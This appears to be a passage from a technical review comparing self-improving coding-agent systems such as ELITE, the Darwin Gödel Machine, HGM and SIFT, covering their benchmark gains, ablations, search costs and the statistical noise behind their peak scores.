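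With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 attempts each, HGM raised the starting agent's score from 41 to 44 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and MGM raised it to 47. On the 59 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent solved 30, HGM's best agent 46 and MGM's 55. MGM's Polyglot score fell to 47 without the two-task comparison and to 44 without the comparison between branches. The score of 44 is two below that of HGM, which has neither comparison. Unless comparing two tasks does harm on its own, scores vary between runs by at least as much as some of the effects under study. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

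A single lineage has no separate branches to combine, because every surviving edit is already part of the same program. It could still use the same evidence, since a best-so-far agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks or read the log of an abandoned version that solved a task the current agent failed. Neither group tested such a lineage, so the gains from sharing may come more from better evidence for each edit than from the archive that supplied it.

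## Can one lineage match an archive by trying several edits at each step?

The Mendel Gödel Machine and Group-Evolving Agents let an agent learn from branches stored in an archive. ELITE, which Ren and colleagues published on 17 November 2026, creates seven new branches at each step, each a separate edit of the same parent, and then merges the compatible ones into a single lineage. It keeps no archive and runs no benchmark tasks during the search.

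Zhang and colleagues gave another reason for keeping an archive, besides escaping local optima. Agents on different branches of the DGM can build the same feature in different ways, and some of those attempts work far better than others. ELITE's seven edits at each step are meant to differ in purpose, so they rarely include two attempts at the same feature, but they offer a wider choice of features.

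### One generation

Each generation starts by prompting the model for seven proposals. The model receives the agent's source code and a short history of earlier edits with the reasons for them. Each proposal must name a limitation visible in the code, one mechanism that would fix it, and the conditions for completing the work. The proposals must not be near-duplicates, and a later step should be able to combine them.

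The coding agent builds each proposal in its own container, starting from the unmodified parent, and has 30 minutes to finish. A script then checks that the patch is not empty, that the Python files compile, that the tools load, and that the edit touches only permitted files. Edits that fail are left out of the merge.

Merging is another coding task for the agent, which gets a fresh copy of the parent and a summary of all seven children. It shortlists one to three children that fit together, reads their full patches, and rewrites the chosen mechanisms as one design. The prompt includes instructions to drop parts that duplicate each other, conflict, are half finished or add needless machinery. It also includes an instruction not to stack several full attempts at each task, which would raise scores but make runs much longer.

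A stricter script tests the merged child by running the agent's main loop on prepared scenarios and checking that every tool call gets a reply, that messages arrive in the right order and that the loop ends. If the child fails, ELITE drops it and starts the next generation from the same parent.

In the DeepSeek run that Ren and colleagues analysed in detail, five of the ten generations changed nothing. In three, the model failed to produce a usable set of proposals, and in two, the stricter script rejected the merged child. The first script passed 41 of 48 edits, and six of its seven rejections were false alarms.

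### What a merge can do

The sixth generation of that run shows how merging works. The parent's shell tool had two faults. It did not return a command's exit code, the number that indicates whether the command succeeded, so a command that failed without printing anything looked the same as one that worked. It also timed out when a command printed a lot of text.

One edit made the tool report exit codes, and another made it read the output continuously while the command ran. Ren and colleagues tried four versions of the tool on two commands. Both commands failed with exit code 7, one silently and the other after printing 100,000 lines.

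| Version of the tool | Silent failure | Large output, then failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | No code | Timed out |
| Edit adding exit codes | Code 7 | Timed out |
| Edit adding continuous reading | No code | 100,000 lines, no code |
| Merged child | Code 7 | 100,000 lines and code 7 |

A rule that kept only the best of the seven children would have dropped one of these two repairs, and the lineage would have needed a later edit to rebuild it.

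The merge can also correct a child's mistake. In a run with Qwen-3.7-Plus, one edit let the file editor accept a near match when it could not find the text to replace. When told to replace the setting timeout_s, which was not in the file, the editor replaced timeout_ms instead. The merged version ignores only differences in spaces at the ends of lines, a common mismatch, so it leaves timeout_ms alone.

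These tests show that the code behaves as its author intended, but not that it helps the agent solve more tasks. Ren and colleagues make this distinction.

### Three systems from the same starting agent

Ren and colleagues ran ELITE, the DGM and HGM from the same scaffold with the same model, which edited the agent and solved the tasks. They repeated each search three times with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, they repeated only ELITE and ran each archive-based system once.

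| Model and system | Searches | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: starting agent | None | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek: DGM | 3 | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek: HGM | 3 | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek: ELITE | 3 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen: starting agent | None | 33.3% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen: DGM | 1 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
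| Qwen: HGM | 1 | 48.3% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen: ELITE | 3 | 45.6% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

On the Pro tasks with DeepSeek, ELITE finished less than one task behind the DGM and less than two behind HGM, gaps that could easily be chance. The DGM and HGM also had an advantage because their searches used results on the same 60 tasks to choose which agents to develop, while ELITE's search used no results.

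None of the searches used the Verified or Polyglot tasks. On Verified, ELITE solved about five more of the 50 tasks than the DGM and four more than HGM. Its weakest DeepSeek run scored 72%, while the strongest of the six archive runs scored 68%. ELITE's weakest run also beat all six archive runs on Polyglot.

The Qwen results support the same conclusion but are less certain. All three ELITE runs scored about two to three tasks below the single DGM and HGM runs on Pro. On Verified, ELITE leads by just over one task, and nobody knows how much the DGM's or HGM's score would change if the search were repeated with this model.

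The comparison doesn't isolate the archive's effect because, unlike the other two, ELITE also uses no task scores and builds seven edits per step. The searches also differed in length. The DGM made about 25 attempts at self-modification per DeepSeek run, HGM about 59 and ELITE about 80, judging by the editing rates and running times that Ren and colleagues report. With about 25 attempts, compared with 80 in its original run, the DGM again had little time to benefit from its side branches.

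Ren and colleagues state that the three budgets are not matched. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) argues that such comparisons need matched budgets and unseen tasks. In its tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, evolved scaffolds did no better than using a similar budget for more work on each task, and they generalised poorly. The ELITE experiments include unseen tasks but no such baseline, so it is unclear how well the starting agent would have done with several attempts at each issue.

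### Most of the gain arrived in one step

Ren and colleagues scored the versions of the agent from one DeepSeek run after the run ended. The starting agent solved 36 of the 60 Pro tasks (60.0%), and the first accepted merged child solved 49 (81.7%). After four more accepted children, two of which scored lower than their parents, the final agent solved 52 (86.7%). The first accepted edit therefore accounted for 21.7 of the 26.7 percentage points gained.

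A model of scaffold improvement that Liu and colleagues use to study the Mendel Gödel Machine would give the opposite curve. An agent has L components, d of which are faulty. Each task needs k components chosen at random, and the agent solves it only if all k work, so its chance of solving a task is

((L − d) / L)^k

The agent has 10 components, 4 of them faulty, and each task needs 3, so it solves 21.6% of tasks. Repairing the faults one by one raises the rate to 34.3%, 51.2%, 72.9% and 100%. Each repair adds more than the one before it, because fewer other faults remain to block the same task.

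ELITE's gains shrank instead. In the model, every component matters equally often, and a perfect scaffold solves every task. A real scaffold may have one fault that causes many tasks to fail and several that each cause a few to fail, and the language model may be unable to solve some tasks with any scaffold. Either would produce a large first gain followed by small ones.

### Did almost any edit repair the same fault?

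The seven separate children from the first accepted step help explain the jump. Ren and colleagues tested each on the same 60 tasks. Six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, each solving 10 to 14 more tasks than the parent. The seventh solved only two tasks (3.3%). The merged child scored 81.7%, below the best single child.

Six edits with different aims would not normally bring such similar gains. The parent failed 24 tasks, and a typical child recovered about half of them. If two edits had repaired unrelated faults, each recovering an independent half, the merged child would have failed only 6 tasks and solved 54. The actual merged child solved 49, so either the edits recovered largely the same tasks or the merge lost some of their gains.

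A shared fault in the starting scaffold would explain the overlap. By the end of the run, the agent had also improved on 8 of the 11 software projects in the Pro set, tied on 2 and declined on 1, which suggests a general weakness more than trouble with one project.

Ren and colleagues do not identify such a fault, but their case studies help narrow down the possible causes. The shell tool still lacked exit codes and timeouts at generation 6, long after the agent had passed 80%, so these gaps probably did not cause the low starting score. The tool-call parser, which turns the model's text into an action, is a better candidate. The starting version handled only one of five formats in a small test, and the agent could not extract commands written in the others. One of the seven children in the first accepted step rewrote this parser, and the merged child's version handled all five formats. But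 the test inputs were constructed, and nothing shows that the other five successful children also changed the parser.

Whatever the fault was, it seems to have mattered mainly on the Pro tasks. The DGM and HGM gained 27 and 28 points there, while their scores on Verified and Polyglot changed by about 1 point or less. Ren and colleagues suggest that repeated optimisation against fixed tasks may encourage changes that suit only those tasks, but one of their ablations weakens that explanation. A version of ELITE that built only one child per step reached 81.7% on Pro and matched the starting agent's 64.0% on both other benchmarks. Its search used no Pro results, so it could not have adapted to the Pro tasks. Some repairs may help mainly on long tasks in large projects.

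### Removing parts of ELITE

Ren and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the next agent, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The results for the full system and the version without checks are averages of three searches, and each of the remaining rows shows a single search.

| Version | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Full ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
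| Test all seven children, keep the best | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Model picks one of the seven by reading them | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Seven proposals built together as one child | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
| One child per step | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| No validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

A single lineage that used test results got the highest Pro score in the comparison, solving 55 of the 60 tasks without an archive. The best of the six DGM and HGM runs solved 54. At each step, the lineage ran all seven children on the same 30 Pro tasks and continued from the best one. This could take up to 210 task attempts per generation, or 2,100 over ten generations, while the DGM and HGM had about 800 each. The lineage also lost 2 points on Polyglot. For a team that cares about one benchmark and can run that many tests, picking the best child looks better than merging. ELITE did better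 on both unseen benchmarks, by about two tasks on Verified and four on Polyglot.

The version with one child per step, the simplest single lineage in the table, ended at 81.7% on Pro, which the full system's analysed run reached with its first accepted edit. It did not improve on the other benchmarks, which suggests that the extra children matter most for improvements that transfer. The comparison is uneven because this version made far fewer edits in total.

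Building more than seven children did not help much. Ren and colleagues also tried three, five and nine per step, running three searches for each number. The Pro score rose from 82.8% with three to 88.9% with nine, about level with HGM. The Verified score peaked at 73.3% with seven and fell to 70.0% with nine.

The version without checks finished with lower scores than the starting agent on all three benchmarks. It allowed the lineage to continue from an agent that could not run properly.

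Merging also offers some protection against bad edits. On a fixed sample of 10 Pro tasks, the merged children in the five accepted steps averaged 68.0%, while their unmerged siblings averaged 48.0%. Part of that gap comes from broken siblings. In the first accepted step, the seven children averaged roughly 70% on the full 60 tasks. Excluding the one that scored 3.3% raises their average to about 80%, close to the merged child's score.

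### Judging an edit by reading it

ELITE depends on a model's ability to tell good code from bad without running the agent on tasks. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) tested that ability in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*. Their system, SIFT, keeps an archive, and a judge model compares the source code of each new agent with that of up to ten strong ones, without seeing any tasks or scores. SIFT turns these comparisons into a ranking by giving each agent a strength θ, chosen so that the probability that agent i beats agent j is θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

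On Terminal-Bench, the ranking of 20 agents agreed well with their scores on the full benchmark (rank correlation 0.72). It was also better than a small test at picking out the best agent. The agent with the top score in the search had solved 19 of 50 sample tasks, but it averaged only 25.0 of 89 on the full benchmark, one fewer than the starting agent. The agent the judge ranked first had solved 18 of the 50 and averaged 32.7 of 89. The judge had identified two problems in the top-scoring agent's code: its new verification step was off by default, and its rewritten shell tool was likely to cause trouble.

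ELITE works under less favourable conditions. It uses one model for everything, including judging, whereas the judge in that experiment was GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the GPT-5 mini that solved the tasks. When Fu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, the overall ranking was almost as good, but the order of its top five agents was no better than chance. The judge's input also mattered. On Polyglot, the rank correlation was 0.68 when the judge read complete files and 0.40 when it read a chain of changes. ELITE's merging step starts from summaries and reads the patches of only a few children, so giving it the finished files might improve its choices.

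Ren and colleagues tried SIFT's method of comparison inside ELITE, with DeepSeek as the judge and no task scores. The lineage reached 85.0% on Pro and 72.0% on Verified, but fell to 46.0% on Polyglot, 18 points below the starting agent. At least one edit that badly hurt the agent on small exercises had passed both the judge and the validity checks. Although this was a single search, it illustrates the main danger of a lineage that never tests itself, which is that the agent can lose an ability its judge does not check for.

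### A better-built starting agent

If the first jump came from repairing a fault, a starting agent with fewer faults should improve more gradually. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE once from mini-SWE-agent, Live-SWE-agent's starting point, using Claude Opus 5.5. Six of the ten generations produced an accepted child, and the researchers scored three of those children.

| Version | Pro tasks solved, of 60 | Pro score |
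|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 43 | 71.7% |
| First accepted child | 44 | 73.3% |
| Third accepted child | 48 | 80.0% |
| Sixth accepted child | 50 | 83.3% |

The first accepted edit gained one task, compared with 13 in the DeepSeek run. The later edits gained six more. On the unseen benchmarks, the final agent scored 78.0% on both Verified and Polyglot, up from 70.0% and 72.0% respectively.

This run is the best evidence in the ELITE experiments that a lineage can keep improving after the obvious repairs. It also supports the idea that the DGM's starting scaffold had an unusual fault, though the model changed too, and a stronger model may cope with a poor scaffold better than a weaker one. Nobody has started the DGM or HGM from mini-SWE-agent with Opus 5.5, so it is not known whether an archive would have improved more.

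### How the DGM's ablation can also be right

In the DGM's ablation, the latest-only run gained 3 points on SWE-bench Verified tasks and the full system gained 30. ELITE's one-child-per-step version follows almost the same rule as the latest-only run, but it gained 21.7 points on SWE-bench Pro. Building several edits at each step cannot explain the difference between the 3-point and 21.7-point gains, because ELITE's version built only one.

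The starting conditions explain it better. An archive is worth keeping when an agent has to get worse before it can improve. From ELITE's starting agent, six of the seven edits in the first accepted step led directly to a large gain, so the search didn't have to go through a loss first. Only about a third of the new versions in the DGM's latest-only run could still edit code, while about 85% of the DeepSeek edits passed ELITE's first check. The DGM's requirement is harder to meet because it uses real tasks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that newer models break their own scaffolds less often.

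A longer run is also more likely to accept a ruinous edit. If one accepted edit in seven were ruinous, a lineage would have a 21% chance of getting through ten accepted edits unharmed and a 2% chance of getting through 26, the number of working versions in the DGM's latest-only run. ELITE's analysed run accepted five edits. A short run with good checks may avoid the damage that a long run would almost certainly suffer and would need an archive or the best-so-far rule to recover from.

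Ren and colleagues list the single lineage among ELITE's limitations and propose combining ELITE with an archive. Seven edits would start from a stored agent, the merged child would join the archive, and the search could later return to older versions. They have not built this system. They also expect longer runs to show how progress changes once the obvious faults are gone, which is when an archive would be most likely to help.

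## How fast does each approach gain, per version, per test and per dollar?

Whether an archive is worth keeping depends partly on how much each kind of search gains per dollar. The table gives each gain in points on the benchmark used to score the search. This was a subset of SWE-bench Verified for the two 2025 runs and 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks for the 2026 runs, which Ren and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Plus.

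| Search | Edits tried | Task attempts | Hours | Cost | Gain in points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, 2025 | 15 | About 3,200 | About 112 of agent time | $7,000 | 36.0 | $194 |
| DGM, 2025 | 80 | At least 2,850 | About two weeks | $22,000 | 30.0 | $733 |
| DGM, DeepSeek | About 25 | 810 | 43.2 | $45 | 26.7 | $1.69 |
| HGM, DeepSeek | About 59 | 800 | 15.7 | $30 | 28.3 | $1.06 |
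| ELITE, DeepSeek | About 80 | 0 | 4.9 | $8 | 25.6 | $0.31 |
| DGM, Qwen | About 28 | 820 | 48.3 | $125 | 16.7 | $7.49 |
| HGM, Qwen | About 59 | 800 | 19.7 | $90 | 15.0 | $6.00 |
| ELITE, Qwen | About 80 | 0 | 7.4 | $20 | 12.3 | $1.63 |

Some entries are estimates. Robeyns and colleagues list the average cost per task for each of SICA's 16 versions, and these averages add up to $32.36. A total cost of about $7,000 therefore covers at most 216 tasks per version, which is consistent with four tests of 50 tasks each. The DGM's 41 working versions attempted at least 60 tasks each and its 39 broken ones attempted 10 each, for a total of 2,850 tasks before the extra tests for its strongest agents. For the 2026 runs, the number of edits is the editing rate multiplied by the running time.

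The single-lineage system cost less per point in both years. The 2025 comparison is loose, because SICA and the DGM both gained about one point per hundred attempts and differed mainly in the cost of each attempt, about $2 for SICA and $5.80 for the DGM. SICA stopped every attempt after five minutes, and its tests included shorter tasks than SWE-bench issues, so the archive did not cause the difference in cost.

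The DGM's control runs are easier to compare because they share a starting agent and a benchmark. The latest-only run gained 3 points for about $10,000, or $3,300 per point, more than four times the full system's cost per point. The run that kept the archive but had the starting agent make every edit gained 19 points for about $10,000. Its cost of $526 per point was the lowest of the three, but its score had flattened, so more spending might not have raised it further.

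The approaches rank differently by gain per edit. SICA gained 2.4 points per edit, the original DGM 0.4, and ELITE 0.3 with DeepSeek. ELITE's figure is low because it builds seven children for every one it keeps. But edits cost much less than testing. SICA's logged edit cost about $6, while testing the resulting version cost about $400.

### How much of the gain arrives early

| Search | Point reached | Share of rounds or accepted edits | Share of total gain |
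|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Round 4 | 27% | 58% |
| SICA | Round 9 | 60% | 83% |
| SICA | Round 14 | 93% | 100% |
| ELITE, DeepSeek | First accepted child | 20% | 81% |
| ELITE, DeepSeek | Fifth accepted child | 100% | 100% |
| ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5.5 | First accepted child | 17% | 14% |
| ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5.5 | Third accepted child | 50% | 71% |
| ELITE from mini-SWE-agent, Opus 5.5 | Sixth accepted child | 100% | 100% |

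By the per-task averages, SICA had spent about a third of its money by round 4 and two-thirds by round 9, so it achieved its gains somewhat faster than it spent its money. The difference was much larger for ELITE. In the analysed DeepSeek run, seven of the ten generations built children. If each of the seven cost about the same, the first accepted child, which accounted for 81% of the gain, had cost a little over $1.

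These shares depend on where a run stops. If SICA had ended at round 4, the share for that round would be 100%. A large early share can therefore mean that the agent fixed an obvious fault quickly, or only that the run was short.

The DGM has no matching row because Zhang and colleagues give only its first and last scores as numbers and plot the rest. The DGM set a new record after its dip at iteration 56, so it was still improving in the last 30% of its run. SICA also improved late, setting its record in round 14 of 15.

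### What a $45 search changes

In September 2026, Fu and colleagues still called the costs of this kind of search "astronomical", citing the $22,000 DGM run, and argued that these costs kept researchers out of the field. Two months later, Ren and colleagues reported running the DGM for $45.

The cost fell nearly 500-fold, for two main reasons. The later search made 810 task attempts, compared with at least 2,850 in the original, and each attempt was about a hundred times cheaper, at under 6 cents. The time fell much less, from two weeks to 43 hours. ELITE took about five hours, but Ren and colleagues caution that the times depend on their settings. The DGM edited one agent at a time, while ELITE built seven children at once.

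Cost alone is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid offline search if the model is cheap. Mini-SWE-agent averaged $0.56 per issue with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 800 attempts with that model would cost about $450. A team might avoid that bill by searching with a cheaper model than the one it deploys. When Ren and colleagues ran the scaffold that ELITE evolved with DeepSeek on Qwen, it outscored those of the DGM and HGM on all three benchmarks.

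ELITE's $8 also excludes a test of whether the final agent is any better, which most teams would want. HGM's total cost with DeepSeek was under 4 cents per attempt. At that rate, testing the final agent on 60 tasks would add about $2, and testing it on all 500 Verified tasks would add about $19, more than the search itself. The lineage that tested all seven children at each step, with up to 2,100 attempts, may have cost about $80, so a single lineage is cheap only if it does little testing.

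### When does an offline search pay for itself?

Live-SWE-agent needs no search before use, so its offline cost is zero. People had to design and test its prompt, but they also had to design and test every other starting scaffold here. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, though, it cost $0.12 more per issue to run than mini-SWE-agent. Dividing the cost of a search by $0.12 gives the number of issues after which the search would have been cheaper.

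| Search | Cost | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE, DeepSeek | $8 | 67 issues |
| HGM, DeepSeek | $30 | 250 issues |
| DGM, DeepSeek | $45 | 375 issues |
| SICA, 2025 | $7,000 | About 58,000 issues |
| DGM, 2025 | $22,000 | About 183,000 issues |

Few teams would have had enough issues to justify a search at 2025 prices, but at the lowest 2026 price, one busy week might be enough. This calculation mixes models, since the $0.12 per issue comes from Sonnet 4.5 and the $8 search cost from DeepSeek. An HGM-sized search with Sonnet 4.5 would cost about $450 and break even after about 3,700 issues.

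It also assumes that the evolved agent costs no more to run than the agent it replaces. If the search costs C, Live-SWE-agent adds r dollars per issue and the evolved agent adds e, the break-even point is

n = C / (r − e)

With C = $8 and r = $0.12, an evolved agent that costs 10 cents more per issue breaks even after 400 issues instead of 67, and one that costs 12 cents more never breaks even. In practice, SICA's average cost per task fell from $1.91 to $1.70 over its run, while the DGM's better agents cost more than its starting agent.

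r can also be negative. In the *SWE-Doctor* tests on SWE-bench Pro, Live-SWE-agent cost 12 cents less per issue than mini-SWE-agent, so an offline search could not have beaten it on cost alone.

With Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent resolved 4.8 percentage points more issues than mini-SWE-agent and cost $0.12 more per issue, or $2.50 per additional solved issue. ELITE's $8 search produced a 9.3-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used. If ELITE's agent costs nothing extra to run, the search also comes to $2.50 per additional solved issue once the agent has attempted about 34 issues, and less after that. But ELITE's gain was easier to make because it started from a weaker scaffold. Live-SWE-agent's gain had disappeared by the 2026 retests on Verified.

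### Judging an edit before testing it

SIFT, the archive-based system built by Fu and colleagues, aims to reduce the largest cost, which is testing. In their Polyglot experiments, editing one new version cost $0.12, ten comparisons by the judge model cost $0.44, and a test on 50 tasks cost $6. SIFT can make and judge about twelve untested versions for the price of one fully tested version.

In SIFT, each new version first attempts four easy tasks, which removes broken agents. The judge then makes its comparisons, and the version joins a queue for the full test. Until that test finishes, the version has its parent's score as a placeholder and can become a parent. Most of SIFT's speed comes from running edits and tests in parallel, and a smaller part comes from building on versions that the judge has compared but that have not finished the full test.

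SIFT ranks every version twice, by the judge's comparisons and by test score, counting from 0 for the best. A version's weight as a possible parent is

w = e^(−(judge rank + score rank)) / (1 + v)

where v is the number of times it has already been a parent. The version that leads both lists starts with a weight of 1, and the one that comes second on both starts with 0.135. The leader has to be chosen seven times before the runner-up becomes the more likely choice.

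| Model solving tasks | Judge | Polyglot score before | After | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Qwen3-Coder 480B | 20.0% | 31.1% | $34 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | GPT-5.4 | 20.0% | 32.0% | $34 | 6.8 |
| o3-mini | GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 35.1% | $87 | 2.1 |

These scores are for all 225 Polyglot tasks. Fu and colleagues report the o3-mini run inconsistently, as 20 edits for $87 in their cost table but as 30 edits, $150 and a little under five hours in their text. Either way, the run made far fewer edits than the DGM's 80 and scored higher than the DGM's 30.7%. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. SIFT reached 29.8% without a judge, about the DGM's level, and 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5 mini as judge.

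SIFT's judge seems to help on SWE-bench as well. On the 60 tasks used to compare SICA, the DGM and HGM, the starting agent scored 40.0%. The two agents the judge ranked highest averaged 50.4% and 53.8% over four tests each, while the top two from a search without a judge averaged 44.6% and 50.4%.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* replaces the judge with a linear formula that predicts an edited agent's solve rate from its parent's solve rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. The agent is a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and retries once. To fit the formula, the researchers made 96 trial edits before the search and tested each one four times on 16 tasks. At each of the search's 24 steps, the agents in an archive of four propose eight edits, and the search builds and tests only the one with the highest predicted solve rate.

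The table gives average scores over twelve runs on tasks not used in the search. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python exercises.

| Rule | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3% | 57.4% | 81.2% | 22.0% |
| Highest-scoring parent | 85.3% | 60.4% | 84.2% | 23.0% |
| HGM's selection rule | 86.5% | 64.0% | 85.1% | 25.7% |
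| Formula | 86.6% | 65.2% | 87.0% | 28.4% |

The formula came first in all four settings, but its lead over HGM's rule was small. With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the lead was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.9 to 4.7). The formula is also a weak predictor: its scores correlated with measured results at only 0.18 to 0.34.

Despite the title, the method does not reduce testing. Every rule had the same budget of 9,280 attempts on Polyglot. Fitting the formula used 7,680 of them, and the search needed only the other 1,600. A team would save money if it could reuse a fitted formula, but the researchers fitted a new one for every run.

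### Does cheaper judging favour an archive?

The "highest-scoring parent" rule in that experiment is the best-so-far rule, so it shows directly what a single lineage gains per test. If the trial edits contributed nothing else, the lineage gained 3.0 points on Polyglot with Sonnet 4.5 from about 1,600 attempts, while HGM's rule gained 6.6 points from 9,280. The lineage gained about 2.6 times as much per attempt but finished lower. It also made only 24 children to HGM's 144, and it wasn't run for the rest of the budget, so we don't know whether it would have caught up.

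Scoring edits in advance also helps a single lineage. At the first step, the archive holds only the starting agent, so the formula selects among eight edits of one parent, as it would in a single lineage. The selected edit scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than the first proposal across the four settings.

Over a longer run, cheap judging probably helps an archive more than a single lineage. Storing old versions costs almost nothing, but testing the children of weak parents is expensive, and a judge reduces that expense. In one SIFT run, the judge ranked version 17 highest, although other versions had higher test scores. A lineage that always edits its best-scoring version so far would have skipped version 17, but SIFT edited it and produced version 25, the best of the 30.

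SIFT's o3-mini score also fell, from 35.1% to 30.1%, when Fu and colleagues removed the penalty for choosing the same parent repeatedly. Without the penalty, the top version gets about 86% of the draws when the two rankings agree, which is close to a single lineage. The 30.1% score was below all four runs with the penalty, though it came from only one run.

A judge's mistakes also do more harm in a single lineage than in an archive. The ELITE lineage that relied on SIFT-style comparisons ended 18 points down on Polyglot. An archive would have kept the earlier versions, and a few dollars of testing could have identified a better one.

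## How much of each curve is sampling noise or a fault of the benchmark?

A self-editing run tests many versions of an agent, and researchers usually report the highest score. That score tends to overstate the agent's ability, because the best-scoring version probably got its score partly by luck.

The peak score in SICA's main run could have come from an agent that stopped improving at round 9. On the 50 SWE-bench tasks that Robeyns and colleagues used, the last seven versions averaged about 45%, and the standard error of one 50-task score at that level is about 7 points. The highest of seven draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.35 standard deviations above the mean. If the seven versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would therefore average about 45 + 1.35 × 7 ≈ 54%. SICA's peak was 53%.

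The 7-point figure is too large for this purpose, though. It includes the luck of which tasks are in the sample, and SICA attempted the same 50 tasks in every round. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, the standard deviation of its score over repeated attempts at n fixed tasks is

SD = √( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ) / n

A task that the agent always solves, or never solves, adds no variance to its score. On 50 tasks, an agent that always solves 15, never solves 20 and has an even chance on the other 15 averages 45%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. In the SWE-Doctor tests, repeated runs of two agents on the same 50 issues had standard deviations of 2.2 and 3.4 points. The usual formula gives 7 points for their average scores.

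By the smaller figure, SICA's score of 27% in round 13 is about six standard deviations below the average of the other six late versions, so the edit almost certainly did harm. Without round 13 the average is 47.5%, and the best of six equal agents would score about 52%, so the peak still looks like luck while performance was flat. Versions with different code probably vary more than repeated runs of one agent, so the right standard deviation is between 3 and 7 points.

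SICA's score probably rose from about 17% to between 45% and 48%. That improvement is too large to be noise, but the last few points of the headline figure are probably noise.

### Scores that 50 tasks cannot produce

Nine of SICA's sixteen SWE-bench scores, including the 17% at the start and the 53% at the peak, are odd percentages, which pass-or-fail scoring on 50 tasks cannot produce. The paper does not explain them, even in its appendices. If SICA gave half credit for attempts that ran out of time, 53% could mean 26.5 points out of 50, and the number of tasks it fully solved could be much lower. Or the loop may have left out one or two attempts that crashed, since 26 of 49 is 53% and 8 of 48 is 17%, which would hardly change the results. The released code may settle the question, but for now it is risky to compare SICA's peak with another system's resolve rate.

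### A curve that rises without any improvement

The same bias affects the shape of a curve. Suppose every version has a true resolve rate of 45%, so that no edit helps or hurts. The table gives the best measured score we would expect after a given number of versions, for the two noise levels discussed above.

| Versions tested | Best score, SD of 3.4 points | Best score, SD of 7 points |
|---|---|---|
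| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 49% | 53% |
| 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 20 | 51% | 58% |
| 40 | 52% | 60% |
| 80 | 53% | 62% |

Both columns rise quickly at first and then slow down, so a plot of the best score to date would look like an agent improving and then approaching a ceiling, even though the agent had not changed. Zhang and colleagues plot the average score of all working versions beside the best score. The average does not have this bias, so it is better evidence of progress, but it can lag behind real gains because an archive also stores failed experiments.

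### Which gaps survive

When two agents attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that exactly one of them solved help show which is better. If the agents are equally good, either one is equally likely to have solved each of these tasks. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the DGM solved 32 of 60 tasks and SICA solved 30. The most favourable case for the DGM is that it solved everything SICA solved and two tasks more. Two equally good agents would split two such tasks 2–0 half the time, so even then the result would be very weak evidence that the DGM is better.

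If two agents are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is like a fair coin flip. Five flips all land the same way one time in 16, and six do so one time in 32. With a single run of each agent on the same tasks, a gap of fewer than six tasks therefore cannot meet the usual 5% standard, however the solved tasks overlap. On a set of 60 tasks, a six-task gap is 10 percentage points. HGM's lead of four tasks over SICA also falls short of the standard.

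The next table applies a rougher test to the main comparisons by dividing each gap by its standard error. A ratio above 2 is conventionally significant. The two DGM ablation rows assume 200 tasks per score. DGM Greedy's 39.7% is not a possible score on 200 tasks, so its row is only approximate.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA's last seven versions over its first four | 27 points | 3.1 | Yes |
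| DGM over latest-only, SWE-bench | 27 points | 5.8 | Yes |
| DGM over DGM Greedy, SWE-bench | 10.3 points | 2.1 | Barely |
| DGM over SICA, same 60 tasks | 3.3 points | 0.4 | No |
| HGM over ELITE, SWE-bench Pro | 1.7 tasks | 2.5 | No, with three searches each |
| Live-SWE-agent over mini-SWE-agent, 2025 | 3.7 points | 2.5 | Only for the 2025 models |

The gap between the full DGM and DGM Greedy matters most, because it is the main evidence that an archive beats a best-so-far lineage. The evidence for this gap is somewhat stronger on Polyglot than on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and DGM Greedy scored 30.0%, more than four standard deviations lower. That difference is unlikely to be luck if Greedy runs vary as little as DGM runs do, but three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. A test that allows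 for this gives a probability of about 6% that a gap at least this large would appear if the two methods were equally good.

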